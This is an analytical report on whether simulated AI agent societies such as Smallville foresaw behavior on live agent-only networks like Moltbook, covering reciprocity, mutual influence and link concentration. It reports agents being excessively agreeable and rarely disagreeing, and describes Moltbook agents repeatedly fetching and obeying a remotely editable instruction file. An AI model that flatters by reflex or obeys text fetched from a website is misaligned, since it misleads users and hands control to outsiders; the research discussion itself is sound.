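# Whether simulated AI agent societies foresaw the behavior of real agent-only networks

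## The simulations, the live networks and what counts as foresight

In 2023 researchers began putting groups of AI agents into simulated towns, game worlds and social networks and reporting what they did. These agents are programs that run on large language models like those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Public websites where nearly every user is an agent followed: Chirper.ai in 2023, Moltbook in January 2026 and, in mid-2026, a small wiki that thousands of agents took over as a message board. These sites can serve as a check on the simulations, though nobody designed them for that. If agents in a closed experiment make friends, found institutions or copy each other's votes, we can look at whether agents on an open website do something similar, and by late 2026 there was enough data to do so.

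### Agents, scaffolds and sandboxes

A language model on its own takes in text and returns text. An *agent* is a program in which a language model repeatedly reads its situation, chooses an action and carries it out. *The Moltbook Files* (2026), a study of Moltbook, breaks this cycle into perception, planning, memory and action. Unlike a chatbot, which waits for a person to type something, an agent can open a file or publish a post and then go on to the next step by itself. For this reason, *Let There Be Claws* (2026) defines agents by their ability to take goal-directed actions rather than only respond to prompts.

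The model makes the choices, and the *scaffold* is the software around it that supplies its instructions, memory, tools and timing. Moltbook's agents mostly run on a scaffold called OpenClaw, free software by the programmer Peter Steinberger. It runs on the user's own computer, where it can read files and connect to messaging apps. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) describes its main parts. A gateway manages connections and runs the tools. Skills are text files, each with instructions for the model on how to do one kind of task. The *heartbeat* is a timer that wakes the agent at regular intervals without a human prompt. Users usually also add a few personality traits, which OpenClaw keeps in another text file.

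The heartbeat matters most for what follows, because it lets an agent visit a website while its user is asleep. OpenClaw's documentation gives a default interval of 30 minutes, or an hour with some logins to Anthropic's models, and the user can change the interval or switch the timer off. At each beat, the software sends the model the same message, which tells it to read the checklist file if there is one, follow it strictly, and reply with a fixed acknowledgment if nothing needs attention. At the 30-minute interval, the agent will probably do whatever is on the checklist twice an hour, indefinitely.

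A *sandbox study* is an experiment in which researchers create all the agents and control the closed world they act in. The best-known example is Generative Agents, a 2023 Stanford experiment by Joon Sung Park and colleagues with 25 agents in a virtual town called Smallville. Project Sid (2024) had about 1,000 agents. An *agent-only network* is an online service whose posts come entirely or almost entirely from AI agents. It differs from a sandbox in who makes the agents, who can enter and who can interfere.

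In a sandbox, one team writes every personality, picks the model and lets nobody else in. On a public network, each agent has an *owner*, the person who set it up and can instruct it, and thousands of owners with different aims make those choices separately. Anyone with an agent can join, which in practice includes spammers, people selling cryptocurrency and security researchers. A sandbox experimenter can also stop the simulation, change one thing and run it again, and knows exactly what the team planted. A careful reader of a sandbox paper can therefore separate *seeded behavior*, which an experimenter or owner planted in some agents, from behavior that arose unprompted. This is harder on a live network, because an owner can prompt an agent at any moment and outsiders see only the resulting post.

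Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, describes Moltbook as an uncontrolled version of the Stanford experiment at roughly a thousand times the scale. The two settings are less alike than this description suggests. Zerhoudi and colleagues point out that researchers build simulations to bring out social behavior, so they give the agents goals, memories and a social context. An agent on Moltbook gets a short list of chores and no particular reason to care about any other agent. Differences between the simulated town and Moltbook could therefore have causes other than scale and missing controls.

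Researchers disagree even about which agents have memory. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) lists agent-level memory as something that Moltbook has and the 25-agent town lacked. Zerhoudi and colleagues say that the simulated agents had memory and that Moltbook's agents carry none from one session to the next. OpenClaw's settings explain part of the disagreement. By default, a heartbeat runs inside the agent's main session, with the earlier conversation available, but an owner can save money by starting every heartbeat in a fresh session with no history. Some Moltbook agents therefore remember earlier conversations and others do not, and outside observers cannot tell which ones do.

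### How Moltbook works

The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook in late January 2026; Li dates the opening to the 28th. Huamani (2026) reports in the Associated Press article *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* that Schlicht wanted his own agent to do more than answer email, so he and the agent coded a site where bots could interact between tasks. The name comes from Moltbot, OpenClaw's name for a few days that month.

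The site uses Reddit's design. Agents write posts in *submolts*, topic communities equivalent to subreddits. Other agents can vote a post up or down, comment on it and reply to comments, which creates a branching discussion under each post. Votes determine a post's score, and the feed can rank posts by score. Agents can also subscribe to submolts and follow each other. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, treat the shared design as the main attraction for research, because the biggest difference between the two sites is that agents use one and people use the other.

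Humans may watch Moltbook, but officially they can take part only through an agent. The developer Simon Willison (2026) described the sign-up process on 30 January in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*. The owner sends the agent a one-line message with a link to a skill file on Moltbook's server. The agent reads the file, installs the skill, registers an account and sends back a link, and the owner then posts on X to confirm ownership. After that, the owner need not do anything.

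The skill file also adds to the agent's heartbeat checklist. In the version Willison saw, an agent that had not visited for four hours or more was to fetch a second file from Moltbook and follow its instructions. In the version Zerhoudi and colleagues quote, the interval is 30 minutes. Because the agent fetches the second file afresh each time, whoever runs the site can change what the agents do by editing a single document, a kind of control that Reddit's management does not have over its users. Moltbook's management redesigned the heartbeat file at the start of March, and Zerhoudi and colleagues found that daily posts fell by half afterward. The instructions also encourage agents to "be the friend who shows up", so some of the sociability on Moltbook comes from instructions that the site gave to every agent that installed the skill.

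A security breach took Moltbook offline within days of its launch. When the site came back on 3 February, after about 44 hours, all the agents' credentials had changed and owners had to reconnect them by hand. On 10 March Meta said it had agreed to acquire Moltbook and would move the team into its Superintelligence Labs, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026). Meta did not disclose the price. The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’* reported that Schlicht and his co-founder Ben Parr would start at the Labs on 16 March.

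### How many agents, and for how long

Counts of the agents on Moltbook differ widely by source. On 30 January, Willison saw 32,912 advertised on the site's homepage. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026), which used an archive of the site's public data, reports 149 for the same day and just over 27,000 by 5 February. By then the site's own figure was more than 1.6 million.

The registration figures are very unreliable. Researchers at the security firm Wiz found only about 17,000 human owners behind the registered agents in the site's exposed database. Gal Nagli of Wiz also said he had his own agent register a million accounts, Huamani reported. If those accounts were still in the total, his demonstration accounted for most of Moltbook's advertised population, and the often-repeated average of 88 agents per owner fits almost none of the owners.

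Activity is a better measure, and De Marzo and colleagues keep the longest record of it. The October 2026 version of their paper covers 27 January to 6 October and includes 4,189,979 posts and 19,617,496 comments by 184,909 agents in 33,324 submolts. About 12% of the 1.5 million registered agents therefore posted or commented at least once.

Most agents did not stay active for long. The number active in a given week peaked near 124,000 during the launch, then fell by more than a factor of ten. New arrivals fell to a few tens per day. In the autumn, the site still received roughly 10,000 posts a day, or five or more a week for each remaining agent.

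The data has two weaknesses. From June onward, the crawler, the program that collects the posts, caught only about 85% of new ones, though that gap is far too small to produce a tenfold decline. Spam is the bigger problem. Bots flooded 33,578 posts, less than 1% of the total, and those threads hold about 10 million comments, half of all the comments collected. De Marzo and colleagues exclude these threads from their analysis, so their results are based on closer to 10 million comments than 20 million.

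The shape of the curve also affects how to read other studies' results. Most research on Moltbook covers the period around its launch. Zhang and colleagues cover nine days, Li fourteen, and Zerhoudi and colleagues forty. These studies describe the site at its most crowded, when the press was watching and owners were competing for screenshots, so some of their findings may hold only for February 2026 and not for agent-only networks in general. De Marzo and colleagues have data from later months, so they can sometimes tell which findings were specific to the launch, and they report that certain early regularities faded.

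### What it takes to have foreseen something

Most researchers who built simulated societies were trying to model people, not to forecast how networks of agents would behave. The survey *The Rise and Potential of Large Language Model Based Agents* (2023) describes the hope for an interactive artificial society in which trustworthy agents perform human behavior, so that social scientists could observe it and run experiments on it. Park and colleagues subtitled their paper on the virtual town "Interactive Simulacra of Human Behavior". Asking whether such work foresaw Moltbook judges it by a goal that most of it didn't have, and failing to foresee Moltbook doesn't count against a simulation as a model of people. The question is still worth asking because these simulations were the main evidence anyone had about how agents behave in groups.

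Deciding what counts as foresight requires rules, because almost any simulation can look prophetic if read generously. A pattern counts as foreseen only if a study from before 2025 reported it. That cutoff is at least a year before Moltbook opened, so no study could have fitted its result to the outcome. The study must also have attributed the pattern to agents, not only to the humans they imitate. If a study used agents as stand-ins for voters and concluded that voters polarize, polarized agents on a website would not confirm that conclusion, because it was about human voters.

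A prediction counts as foresight only if it is specific enough to fail. The prediction that attention on a network of agents will be very unequal, with most posts ignored and a few enormously popular, is too general. Moltbook does show this pattern, which statisticians call a *heavy-tailed distribution*, but De Marzo and colleagues describe heavy tails as ubiquitous in systems ranging from biological networks to financial markets, so it is hard to imagine a website where the prediction would have failed. A more specific forecast would give a value for the exponent that measures how fast very large discussions become rare. That exponent is about 1.7 to 1.9 on Reddit. Someone who had predicted in 2024 that agents would fall in the same range would have been wrong, because the fitted value on Moltbook is 2.22, which means giant threads are somewhat rarer there.

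Finally, a simulation has to do better than the simple guess that agents will behave like Reddit users. Anyone can make that guess without a simulation, because language models learn from a great deal of Reddit text. Ethan Mollick of the Wharton School told the Associated Press that an agent sent to post on Moltbook will write something very like a Reddit comment with AI tropes attached. Willison found plenty of what he called "the expected science fiction slop" on the site in its first week. The guess also fits some of the statistics. For instance, comments on a Moltbook post tail off with time much as they do on human social media.

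Behavior on human networks doesn't always predict behavior on agent networks. Downvotes typically make up 10 to 20% of all votes on Reddit, by the figures that Zerhoudi and colleagues cite, but 0.31% on Moltbook, according to De Marzo and colleagues. A sandbox study that had reported that agents almost never downvote would have given readers information they couldn't get from Reddit. Simulations could have been most useful in predicting such differences, which should count for more than any number of similarities.

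Each pattern gets one of four verdicts based on these conditions. It is *foreseen* if a claim meets all of them and the live record agrees. It is *partly foreseen* if the live record supports only part of the claim, such as the direction but not the size, or if the claim came true but fails one of the conditions, for example because the plain guess would have done as well. It is *missed* if the live networks show it clearly and the simulations reported the opposite or nothing. It is *untested* if the live record is not enough to decide, either because nobody has measured the right thing or because the networks' owners may have introduced the behavior themselves.

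## Friendship and cooperation in Smallville and on Moltbook

In *Generative Agents*, Park, Morris and colleagues (2023) ran 25 agents for two game days in Smallville, a town styled after the video game The Sims. By the end, half the agents had heard about a Valentine's Day party, most knew of each other, and five guests had turned up at the right café at the right time. Park and colleagues say that verbs such as "know", "invite" and "remember" are shorthand when applied to the agents and don't imply genuine agency. Studies of Moltbook often compare it with this experiment.

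### How the Smallville agents worked

The researchers wrote a one-paragraph starting description of each agent. John Lin, for example, is a pharmacist who lives with his wife Mei and son Eddy, likes his neighbor Sam Moore and discusses local politics with a colleague. The software splits the paragraph at its semicolons and stores each phrase as a memory, so John already has a family, a job and several acquaintances in memory on the first morning.

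Every agent ran on GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model that could not take in two days of experience at once. Most of the scaffold exists to get around this limit. The scaffold keeps a *memory stream*, a running list of what the agent has done and perceived. Each entry is a plain English sentence, with a record of when it was created and last retrieved.

When the agent has to decide something, the scaffold scores every memory in three ways. Recency falls by 0.5% for each game hour since the last retrieval, so a memory that has lain unused for a day keeps about 89% of its value. Importance is a number from 1 to 10 that the language model assigns when the memory is new. Cleaning a room got a 2, and asking a crush on a date got an 8. Relevance measures how closely the memory matches the current situation. For this, the scaffold turns both texts into *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent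 meaning, and takes the cosine of the angle between them, which is higher for texts that are more alike. It then rescales all three numbers to run from 0 to 1 and adds them:

score = recency + importance + relevance

The highest-scoring memories go into the model's prompt, as many as fit.

Agents with only their memories to draw on made some odd choices. When the researchers asked the student Klaus Mueller to pick one acquaintance to spend an hour with, he named a dorm neighbor he often passed but hardly talked to. *Reflection* is meant to fix this. Once the importance scores of recent events add up to more than 150, which happened two or three times a day, the scaffold gives the model the agent's latest 100 memories and asks it what questions could be answered from them. The scaffold then retrieves memories for each question, asks the model for conclusions, and stores those in the memory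 stream with the agent's other memories. With reflections available, Klaus picked Maria Lopez, who shared his interest in research.

The scaffold also has the model plan each agent's day. Without a plan, Klaus would eat lunch at noon, at 12:30 and at one, because lunch is sensible at each of those times. The model drafts the day in five to eight parts, then breaks these into hours and finally into stretches of 5 to 15 minutes. If the agent notices something, the model chooses whether the agent continues with its plan or reacts. When two agents talk, the model writes each line using what the speaker remembers about the other. For instance, Sam Moore met Latoya Williams in the park, heard about her photography project and, the next time they met, asked how it was going.

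To test whether memories, reflections and plans mattered, Park and colleagues had 100 people rank agents' interview answers by how believable they were. The full version ranked first, and the version without any of the three ranked last, slightly behind human crowdworkers who had answered in character. But the researchers removed these parts only for the interviews, after every agent had gone through the two days with all of them. The ranking is therefore good evidence that memory makes an individual agent more believable, but it doesn't show whether a town of agents without memory would have managed to hold a party.

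### The party and the election

At the start, the researchers gave two agents one piece of news each. Isabella Rodriguez was planning a Valentine's Day party at Hobbs Cafe from 5 to 7 p.m., and Sam Moore was running for mayor. Two game days later, the researchers asked all 25 agents about both and checked every yes against the agent's memory stream to find the conversation in which it had heard the news. Thirteen agents knew about the party, including Isabella, and eight knew about the candidacy, including Sam. None of the agents that said yes had made it up. Park and colleagues write that the candidacy became "the talk of the town", though 17 of the 25 agents hadn't heard about it.

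The Smallville researchers measured relationships by asking each agent whether it knew of each of the others, and counted a tie if both agents in a pair said yes. The share of possible pairs with a tie, called the network's density, rose from 0.167 at the start to 0.74 at the end. Among 25 agents, that is an increase from about 50 to 222 of 300 possible pairs. The average agent went from 4 acquaintances to nearly 18.

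This test sets a low bar for a relationship. In John Lin's description, he knows one neighbor well and only "knows of" two others, but the density figure treats all three the same. In a town with one café, agents that store whatever they see could pass the test without becoming anything like friends.

Five of the 12 invited agents came to the party. Three of the others said they had conflicting plans; the painter Rajiv, for example, was busy with an upcoming show. The remaining four said they were interested but never planned to go.

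Besides Isabella's intention and Sam's candidacy, Park and colleagues planted Maria's crush on Klaus and some starting relationships for everyone. The agents came up with the rest. Isabella invited customers and decorated the café, Maria agreed to help, and that night Maria asked Klaus to the party. So the experiment showed that agents can spread and carry out a social plan given to one of them, but not that they would think of having a party themselves. The numbers also come from one two-day run, which cost thousands of dollars in model fees, so it's unknown how much they would vary between runs.

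Park and colleagues also noticed that the agents were too agreeable. Other agents kept suggesting additions to the party, such as a Shakespeare reading or a professional networking event, and Isabella rarely said no. When later asked about English literature, Isabella claimed to be very interested in it, although nothing in the character's description suggested this. The researchers list the agreeableness among the errors and suspect it came from instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow instructions and be helpful. Isabella's claimed interest in literature is the only sign in the experiment that agents changed each other's interests.

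Later accounts made the result sound stronger. Zerhoudi and colleagues describe agents that "spontaneously organize social events", which leaves out the planted intention. Eziz (2026), in *Fast Response or Silence*, cites the experiment as early evidence that small groups of agents can form relationships and coordinate. By the time Moltbook opened, people roughly expected that agents left together would get to know each other, remember each other and do things together. This expectation goes beyond what happened in Smallville, but it can be tested.

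### Who answers whom on Moltbook

If agents have relationships, they should at least return to the conversations they start. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that the original poster had joined the discussion in only 8.6% of 519,297 threads with at least one comment. They cite figures of 30 to 40% for Reddit. Their abstract says that 91.4% of post authors never return, but this is a percentage of threads, so an agent is counted once for each thread it started.

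Reciprocity is the share of links from one agent to another that are returned, as when one agent comments on another's post and the other replies or comments in return. The same data had 1,151,825 links between agents and 18,855 pairs with links in both directions. Each pair accounts for two links, so reciprocity was 3.3%. Zerhoudi and colleagues compare this with 22 to 60% on human platforms. The gap is large, although the 22% isn't directly comparable because it comes from Twitter and counts follows rather than replies.

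Two other studies got different numbers. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which analyzed 148,000 agents during Moltbook's first month, put reciprocity at 2.9%. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) found 19.7% in the first three and a half days. Size probably explains some of this difference. Holtz's data has about 6,000 active agents, and two busy agents are more likely to meet again among 6,000 than among 120,000.

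Mass commenters probably explain part of it too. In Li and colleagues' data up to 8 February, two accounts wrote about 18% of the 1.8 million comments. Such an account creates a link to every agent it comments on, and few of those agents will write back, so the 3.3% may understate how often two ordinary agents answer each other. But even Holtz's 19.7% is below the 30 to 70% that Holtz cites for some human networks.

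Missing data is another reason to treat these figures as approximate. Moltbook's API did not let Zerhoudi and colleagues page through deep threads, so their crawler missed some replies to comments, though they later collected fuller copies of 7,243 busy threads. An author who returns to a thread will often do so by answering a commenter, and the crawler could miss those replies. De Marzo and colleagues, whose crawler fetched long threads in pieces, found replies to comments in about 87% of discussions with at least 25 comments. The true share of threads with an absent author is therefore probably lower than 91.4%, but it would fall to Reddit's level only if the crawler had missed the author in more than a fifth of all threads.

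Eziz's comparison with humans is cleaner because it applies the same calculations to Moltbook's first week and to Reddit threads from the same period. Most comments on Moltbook never got a direct reply. When replies came, they typically arrived within seconds, while Reddit users kept replying for much longer. Eziz takes this as a sign that agents rarely return to a thread, but adds that the site's post ranking or posting limits could produce the same pattern. Replies this fast probably come from agents that watch the feed constantly rather than checking it every half hour.

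Relationships also require agents to stay active. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 92.7% of the 53,809 agents with at least five posts or comments had been silent for more than two days when the data ended. Some may have come back after such a short silence, but the site's tenfold decline in weekly activity suggests that most did not.

Holtz's main question was whether this activity is social at all. If a hundred agents each react to the same popular post, the page fills with comments and looks lively, but no two agents have interacted. Holtz calls this possibility an "as-if performance" and looked for signs of interaction that it would lack, such as repeated exchanges between the same agents and conversations that continue past the first reply. There was little of either. About 93.5% of comments got no reply, and 34.1% of all messages were exact duplicates. Seven templates accounted for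 16.1% of everything on the site, and some of them were advertisements for cryptocurrency.

The average agent in Holtz's data had replied to 11.7 others, fairly close to the 18 acquaintances of the average Smallville agent. But the median was 1, because a few agents replied to huge numbers of others and most replied to hardly anyone. Comparing the two networks' densities would be misleading. Holtz's is only 0.002, but a high density in a network that large would require each agent to know thousands of others, which nobody would expect.

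Holtz leaves open whether agents on Moltbook are thinly imitating human behavior or are social in their own way. The second possibility is difficult to test because we don't know what to look for other than conversation and lasting contact. The evidence from Moltbook's first weeks mostly suggests that the agents were not social in the ordinary sense of the word.

There is less evidence on whether agents can complete tasks together. *Governance by Design* (2026) cites a finding by Yee and Sharma that cooperative tasks on Moltbook succeeded 6.7% of the time. The paper describes this coordination as statistically detectable but not reliable, and suggests that a success rate above 25% would be enough to support institutions. That threshold is the paper's own proposal, so it deserves little weight.

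*The Crowd in the Machine* (2026) attributes Moltbook's thin social life to the lack of an outside task for which the agents needed each other. Moltbook gave them only a platform and instructions, whereas agents in other incidents in 2026 had a hard shared task and did coordinate. Smallville fits this explanation quite well. The researchers had put the plan for a party in Isabella's memory, and she needed guests for it.

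### Whether agents change each other

Agents could also influence one another without becoming friends, for example by noticing which posts get upvotes and writing more like that. To measure this influence, Li and colleagues define *AI socialization* as a change in an agent's observable behavior that comes from sustained interaction with other agents, beyond what would have happened anyway. They exclude other changes because an agent's owner might edit its instructions, or a big news story might give every agent the same thing to write about.

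The researchers first measured how much individual agents changed over time. For each agent with at least ten posts, they split the posts into an earlier and a later half, averaged the embeddings of each half, and compared the two averages. The change was modest, and smallest among the agents that posted most. Agents also drifted in different directions, and on average they got no closer to the site's typical post.

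The next test was about feedback. Li and colleagues divided each agent's posts into consecutive blocks of, for example, ten. Within a block, they took the best-scoring 30% and the worst-scoring 30% by upvotes minus downvotes, and asked whether the agent's next block moved toward the best posts and away from the worst. If *d* is the distance between two averages (one minus the cosine), the measure is:

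net progress = [*d*(next, worst) − *d*(current, worst)] − [*d*(next, best) − *d*(current, best)]

An agent that learns from votes should score above zero. To find out what chance alone would produce, the researchers shuffled the scores among the posts in each block and recalculated. The real results centered on zero and looked almost the same as the shuffled ones.

To test whether agents influence each other, Li and colleagues compared an agent's posts before and after it commented on another agent's post, using windows of, for example, 20 posts on each side. The later posts didn't resemble the other agent's post any more than the earlier ones did, and the result was much the same for random posts from the same day that the agent hadn't commented on. The researchers conclude that agents have strong inertia. An agent's posts seem to depend on its model and initial prompt, and hardly at all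 on the agents it interacts with.

This is careful work, especially the shuffling, but the tests could miss some effects. The data ends on 8 February, less than two weeks after the launch, when the average author had written 7.5 posts. Only unusually prolific agents have 20 posts both before and after a comment, and the researchers found that these agents change least. The feedback test is also limited by tied scores, since more than half of Moltbook's posts get no upvotes, according to Zerhoudi and colleagues. When most posts in a block have the same score, the choice of "best" and "worst" is nearly arbitrary, and a weak response to votes would be hard to see. I therefore read the result as ruling out only strong learning from votes among heavy posters.

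Li and colleagues also asked agents directly, in 45 posts across different communities, to name influential users or notable posts. Fifteen of these posts got comments, five got comments that mentioned a user or post, and only one got references to accounts or posts that really existed. They interpret this as a lack of shared memory. Since two thirds of the posts got no comments, it may be better evidence that agents rarely answer questions.

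Feng and colleagues seem to disagree, writing that agents "respond strongly to social rewards" and converge on the norms of their communities. For each agent, they found the post with the most upvotes and calculated what share of the agent's posts came after it. The share was about 60% among agents with the most karma (Moltbook's running total of approval) and fell to about 35% toward the middle of the karma ranking. They interpret the higher figure as a sign that agents post more after a success.

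This test doesn't compare its results with chance. If an agent's best post falls at a random place among its posts, the expected share of posts after it is a third for an agent with three posts and 45% for an agent with ten. So 35% is about what we would expect by chance for agents that rarely post. The 60% is above chance, but timing might explain it. The audience was largest around the launch, so an agent that joined early and stayed would tend to have its most successful post early, before most of its other posts.

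Feng and colleagues also compared posts with the agent's *persona*, the description on its profile. After their most-upvoted post, 71% of 9,214 agents wrote posts that were less like their persona than before. But the upvotes may have had nothing to do with this, because similarity to the persona fell over an agent's first seven days whether or not it had a success. Posts that mint a token called mbc-20, which are mostly a line of code, also make up 57.2% of the dataset, so an agent that started minting halfway through the month would look as if it had drifted from its persona.

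Their evidence on shared templates is better. They grouped similar posts in 189 submolts and had a language model judge whether each group followed a clear pattern. At least one group did in 130 of those submolts. Some agents objected when mbc-20 posts flooded the site. Feng and colleagues found 886 posts discussing the flood in submolts unrelated to crypto, and 305 of them were complaints, including one about a feed that was "90% JSON blobs".

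The two studies mostly measure different things. Feng and colleagues measure how much agents post after a success and how far they stray from their profile, while Li and colleagues measure whether posts become more like the ones that did well. An agent could post more and stray from its profile without its posts becoming more like those that other agents liked. The studies conflict only if Feng and colleagues showed that upvotes cause the changes they measured, and they didn't show this because they had no baseline.

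*Attraction, Not Adaptation* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that shared templates don't require agents to change either. The study used 100 days of data from 42 submolts. Posts became significantly more alike over time in 12 submolts and less alike in 8. But agents active in at least ten separate weeks did not grow significantly more alike in any of the 12 converging submolts. Newcomers' first posts already resembled the submolt they chose, with an average similarity of 0.47, compared with 0.34 for a random other submolt. Agents that fitted in also stayed slightly longer, 3.7 weeks on average compared with 3.4.

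A submolt can develop its own style because of which agents join and leave. Owners may even be the ones choosing the submolt, since an agent whose instructions are about a particular cryptocurrency will post in the submolt for it. The researchers couldn't check this because the instructions are private. They also left out the general submolt, where most agents post, so their result may not apply there.

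Agents do react to each other's posts, though they can do so without changing the kind of posts they write later. The complaints about mbc-20 were reactions to what other agents had posted. Feng and colleagues also found that hostile comments were more common under hostile posts, at 13.7% compared with 3.6%.

### Verdicts on the four patterns

Smallville partly predicted the spread of news on Moltbook. Talk of mbc-20 reached 60 submolts where no minting posts had appeared, but anyone who had used Reddit would have predicted that kind of spread. In Smallville, the researchers could trace each piece of news from one conversation to the next. Nobody has done this on Moltbook, where agents may instead have read the same feed or heard the news from their owners.

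Smallville was a poor guide to whether agents on Moltbook would form lasting ties. Smallville's agents quickly got to know most of the town and could resume earlier conversations, while Moltbook's agents seldom answer each other, seldom return to their own threads and mostly disappear within weeks. The exact percentages are uncertain, but reciprocity is below the usual human range in every dataset. Park and colleagues, however, counted agents that knew of each other after two days, and the expectation of friendship came from later readers.

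Smallville partly predicted joint activity, though this is the least certain of the four verdicts. A success rate of 6.7% suggests that agents sometimes coordinate, but much less reliably than one would expect from the Smallville party. A closer test would be to have one Moltbook agent organize an event, then count how many others attend.

Smallville did not foresee the apparent lack of mutual influence among agents on Moltbook. The only hint of such influence in Smallville is Isabella's new love of literature. On Moltbook, neither the feedback tests nor the 100-day record of long-term members shows agents growing more like those around them. Even if one anecdote is too little to count as a prediction, Smallville still missed this pattern, which is fairly clear on Moltbook.

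Park and colleagues' observation that their agents were too agreeable, which they reported as an error, held up better. Zerhoudi and colleagues classified how comments on Moltbook relate to the posts above them and found that only 0.01% of the relations were disagreements. Feng and colleagues likewise found much less conflict in agents' comments than in comments on Reddit. Excessive agreeableness therefore counts as foreseen, and a prediction based on Reddit would have missed it.

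## Concentration of links and attention in a 2023 simulation and on Moltbook

On most social networks, a few users have a huge number of connections and nearly everyone else has few. Smallville, with only 25 agents, was too small to show whether agents would form the same pattern. De Marzo, Pietronero and Garcia (2023) tested this with about 2,000 agents in *Emergence of Scale-Free Networks in Social Interactions among Large Language Models*. They cite the rise of Chirper.ai as one reason for the work, so their simulation, unlike most at the time, was partly about agents themselves and not only about the people agents imitate.

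### A network built from a list of names

The network grew by one agent at a time, each running on GPT-3.5. Each new agent received a prompt describing a "virtual social network", with instructions to connect to a fixed number, *m*, of the agents already there. The prompt listed those agents in random order, each with a random three-character name and its current number of links. The new agent answered with names, and the software added the links before the next agent arrived. The agents did not post or read anything, and each chose its links only once, on arrival.

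The researchers ran four versions of the simulation, which either showed or hid the link counts and either kept agents' names fixed or reshuffled them before every new arrival.

| | Link counts shown | Link counts hidden |
|---|---|---|
| **Names fixed** | A few agents get almost all the links | Very unequal, but older agents have no advantage |
| **Names reshuffled** | Very unequal, and older agents tend to have more links | Random network in which most agents have similar numbers of links |

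When the simulation kept names fixed but hid link counts, some agents still became very popular, including late arrivals. This was surprising because newcomers who know nothing about popularity should choose more or less at random. The researchers suspected that GPT-3.5 favored certain combinations of characters, perhaps because they are common in its training text. Reshuffling the names supported this. A favored name still attracted links, but they went to a different agent each time, and with counts hidden the network became random.

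When names were fixed and newcomers could see the link counts, agents with favored names attracted early links, their higher counts attracted more, and a handful of agents collected nearly all the links. De Marzo and colleagues considered this network unrealistic and based their main conclusion on the version with reshuffled names and visible counts, which looked more like human networks. But Moltbook's agents keep their names and their profiles show follower counts, so the version with the extreme hubs is the closest of the four to Moltbook.

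### Preferential attachment

*Preferential attachment* is the tendency of newcomers to link to those who already have many links. The usual model makes the chance of linking to an agent depend on its number of links, *k*:

chance of a link ∝ *k*^μ

The exponent μ sets how much popularity matters. Suppose three agents have 1, 2 and 7 links. At μ = 0, popularity makes no difference and each agent attracts a third of the newcomers. At μ = 1, an agent's chance of attracting a newcomer is proportional to its number of links, so the three attract 10%, 20% and 70%. At μ = 2, the chance is proportional to the square of that number (1, 4 and 49), so they attract about 2%, 7% and 91%.

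These differences compound as the network grows. If μ is below 1, very large hubs are rare, and if it is above 1, a few agents end up with nearly all the links. At μ = 1, the links follow a *power law*, meaning that the share of agents with *k* links is proportional to *k*^−α. Network scientists call such a network scale-free. Hubs are rarer when α is larger. At α = 2, for example, agents with 200 links are a quarter as common as agents with 100.

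For the version with reshuffled names and visible counts, the 2023 study reports α = 1.93 ± 0.12, which the researchers describe as very close to the value for Twitter. They also compared snapshots of the growing network to see which agents newcomers had chosen. If μ is 1, the chances summed over all values up to *k* should grow like *k*², and the measured curve approached this shape as the network grew. The researchers still wanted further analysis because their networks were small and larger ones were expensive to simulate.

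The exponent of 2 is surprising, though, because the standard model with μ = 1 gives 3. After *t* arrivals, the network has about *mt* links, each with two ends. The next newcomer adds *m* links, so an agent with *k* links gains *m* × *k*/(2*mt*), or *k*/(2*t*), on average. An agent's links therefore grow with the square root of time, and one that arrived at time *s* has about *m*√(*t*/*s*) of them. To have more than *k* links, an agent must be among the first *t*(*m*/*k*)² arrivals. The share of agents with more than *k* links therefore falls as 1/*k*², and the share with exactly *k* falls as 1/*k*³.

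An exponent below 2 also couldn't last as this simulated network grew. It implies that the average number of links per agent keeps rising, but each newcomer adds *m* links, so the average stays near 2*m*. Perhaps GPT-3.5 favored popular agents slightly more than proportionally, or the network was too small for a reliable fit. The 1.93 might also describe the share of agents with more than *k* links, which the researchers plotted and for which the standard value is 2, although they present it as the ordinary exponent. In any of these cases, a Moltbook figure near 1.93 would be weaker confirmation than it seems.

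### Links between agents on Moltbook

Follows would be the closest match to the simulation's links, but Holtz notes that Moltbook's API doesn't reveal who follows whom. It does give each agent's total. *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (Ting, Minetaki and colleagues, 2026) describes the distribution of these totals as a power law, but its sample has only 3,050 posts. The larger studies use comments instead, linking one agent to another if the first has commented on something the second wrote.

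On Moltbook, an agent has one incoming link for each different agent that has commented on its writing. Agents receive very unequal numbers of these links. Hou and Ji (2026), in *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook*, collected the site's posts and comments on 2 February and found 161,320 links among 17,417 agents. The top 10% of agents received nearly half of the incoming links, but a pure power law with an exponent of 2 would have given them more than three quarters.

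Sodano, Sciangula and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Fragility in LLM-based Social Networks*, provide the most direct comparison with 1.93. They fitted an exponent of 1.53 to incoming links among 39,924 agents, well outside the simulation's range. The fit is poor, with the fitted and actual cumulative curves about 19 percentage points apart at some point. If the fitted law held even for the highest link counts, the most popular agent would typically have hundreds of millions of commenters, far more than there are agents, but it had 1,031. Sodano and colleagues conclude that the network is not strictly scale-free.

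The simulation therefore predicted the general shape of the distribution of incoming links, but with the wrong exponent. Under this comparison's criteria, the inequality in incoming links counts as only partly foreseen, because anyone who had used Reddit or Twitter would also have expected a few agents to get most of the attention.

Measured by number of commenters, no agent on Moltbook became a hub as extreme as those in the fixed-name version of the simulation. Even the agent with 1,031 commenters received comments from fewer than 3% of the agents in the data. In *Let There Be Claws*, which covers the first twelve days, the most commenters any agent had was 423. That figure is probably too low, because the crawler collected at most 100 comments per post and missed most of the comments on the most popular posts. Moltbook also differs from the simulation in ways that should weaken any preference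 for certain names. Its agents run on different models, have names that somebody chose, and see a feed of posts instead of a list of every agent.

Moltbook's largest hubs are agents that comment on many others' posts. In *Let There Be Claws*, one agent commented on posts by 3,473 others, eight times the highest number of incoming links for any agent. Hou and Ji also found a broader distribution for outgoing links than for incoming ones. In Holtz's data from Moltbook's first days, a typical agent had heard from six others but replied to only one.

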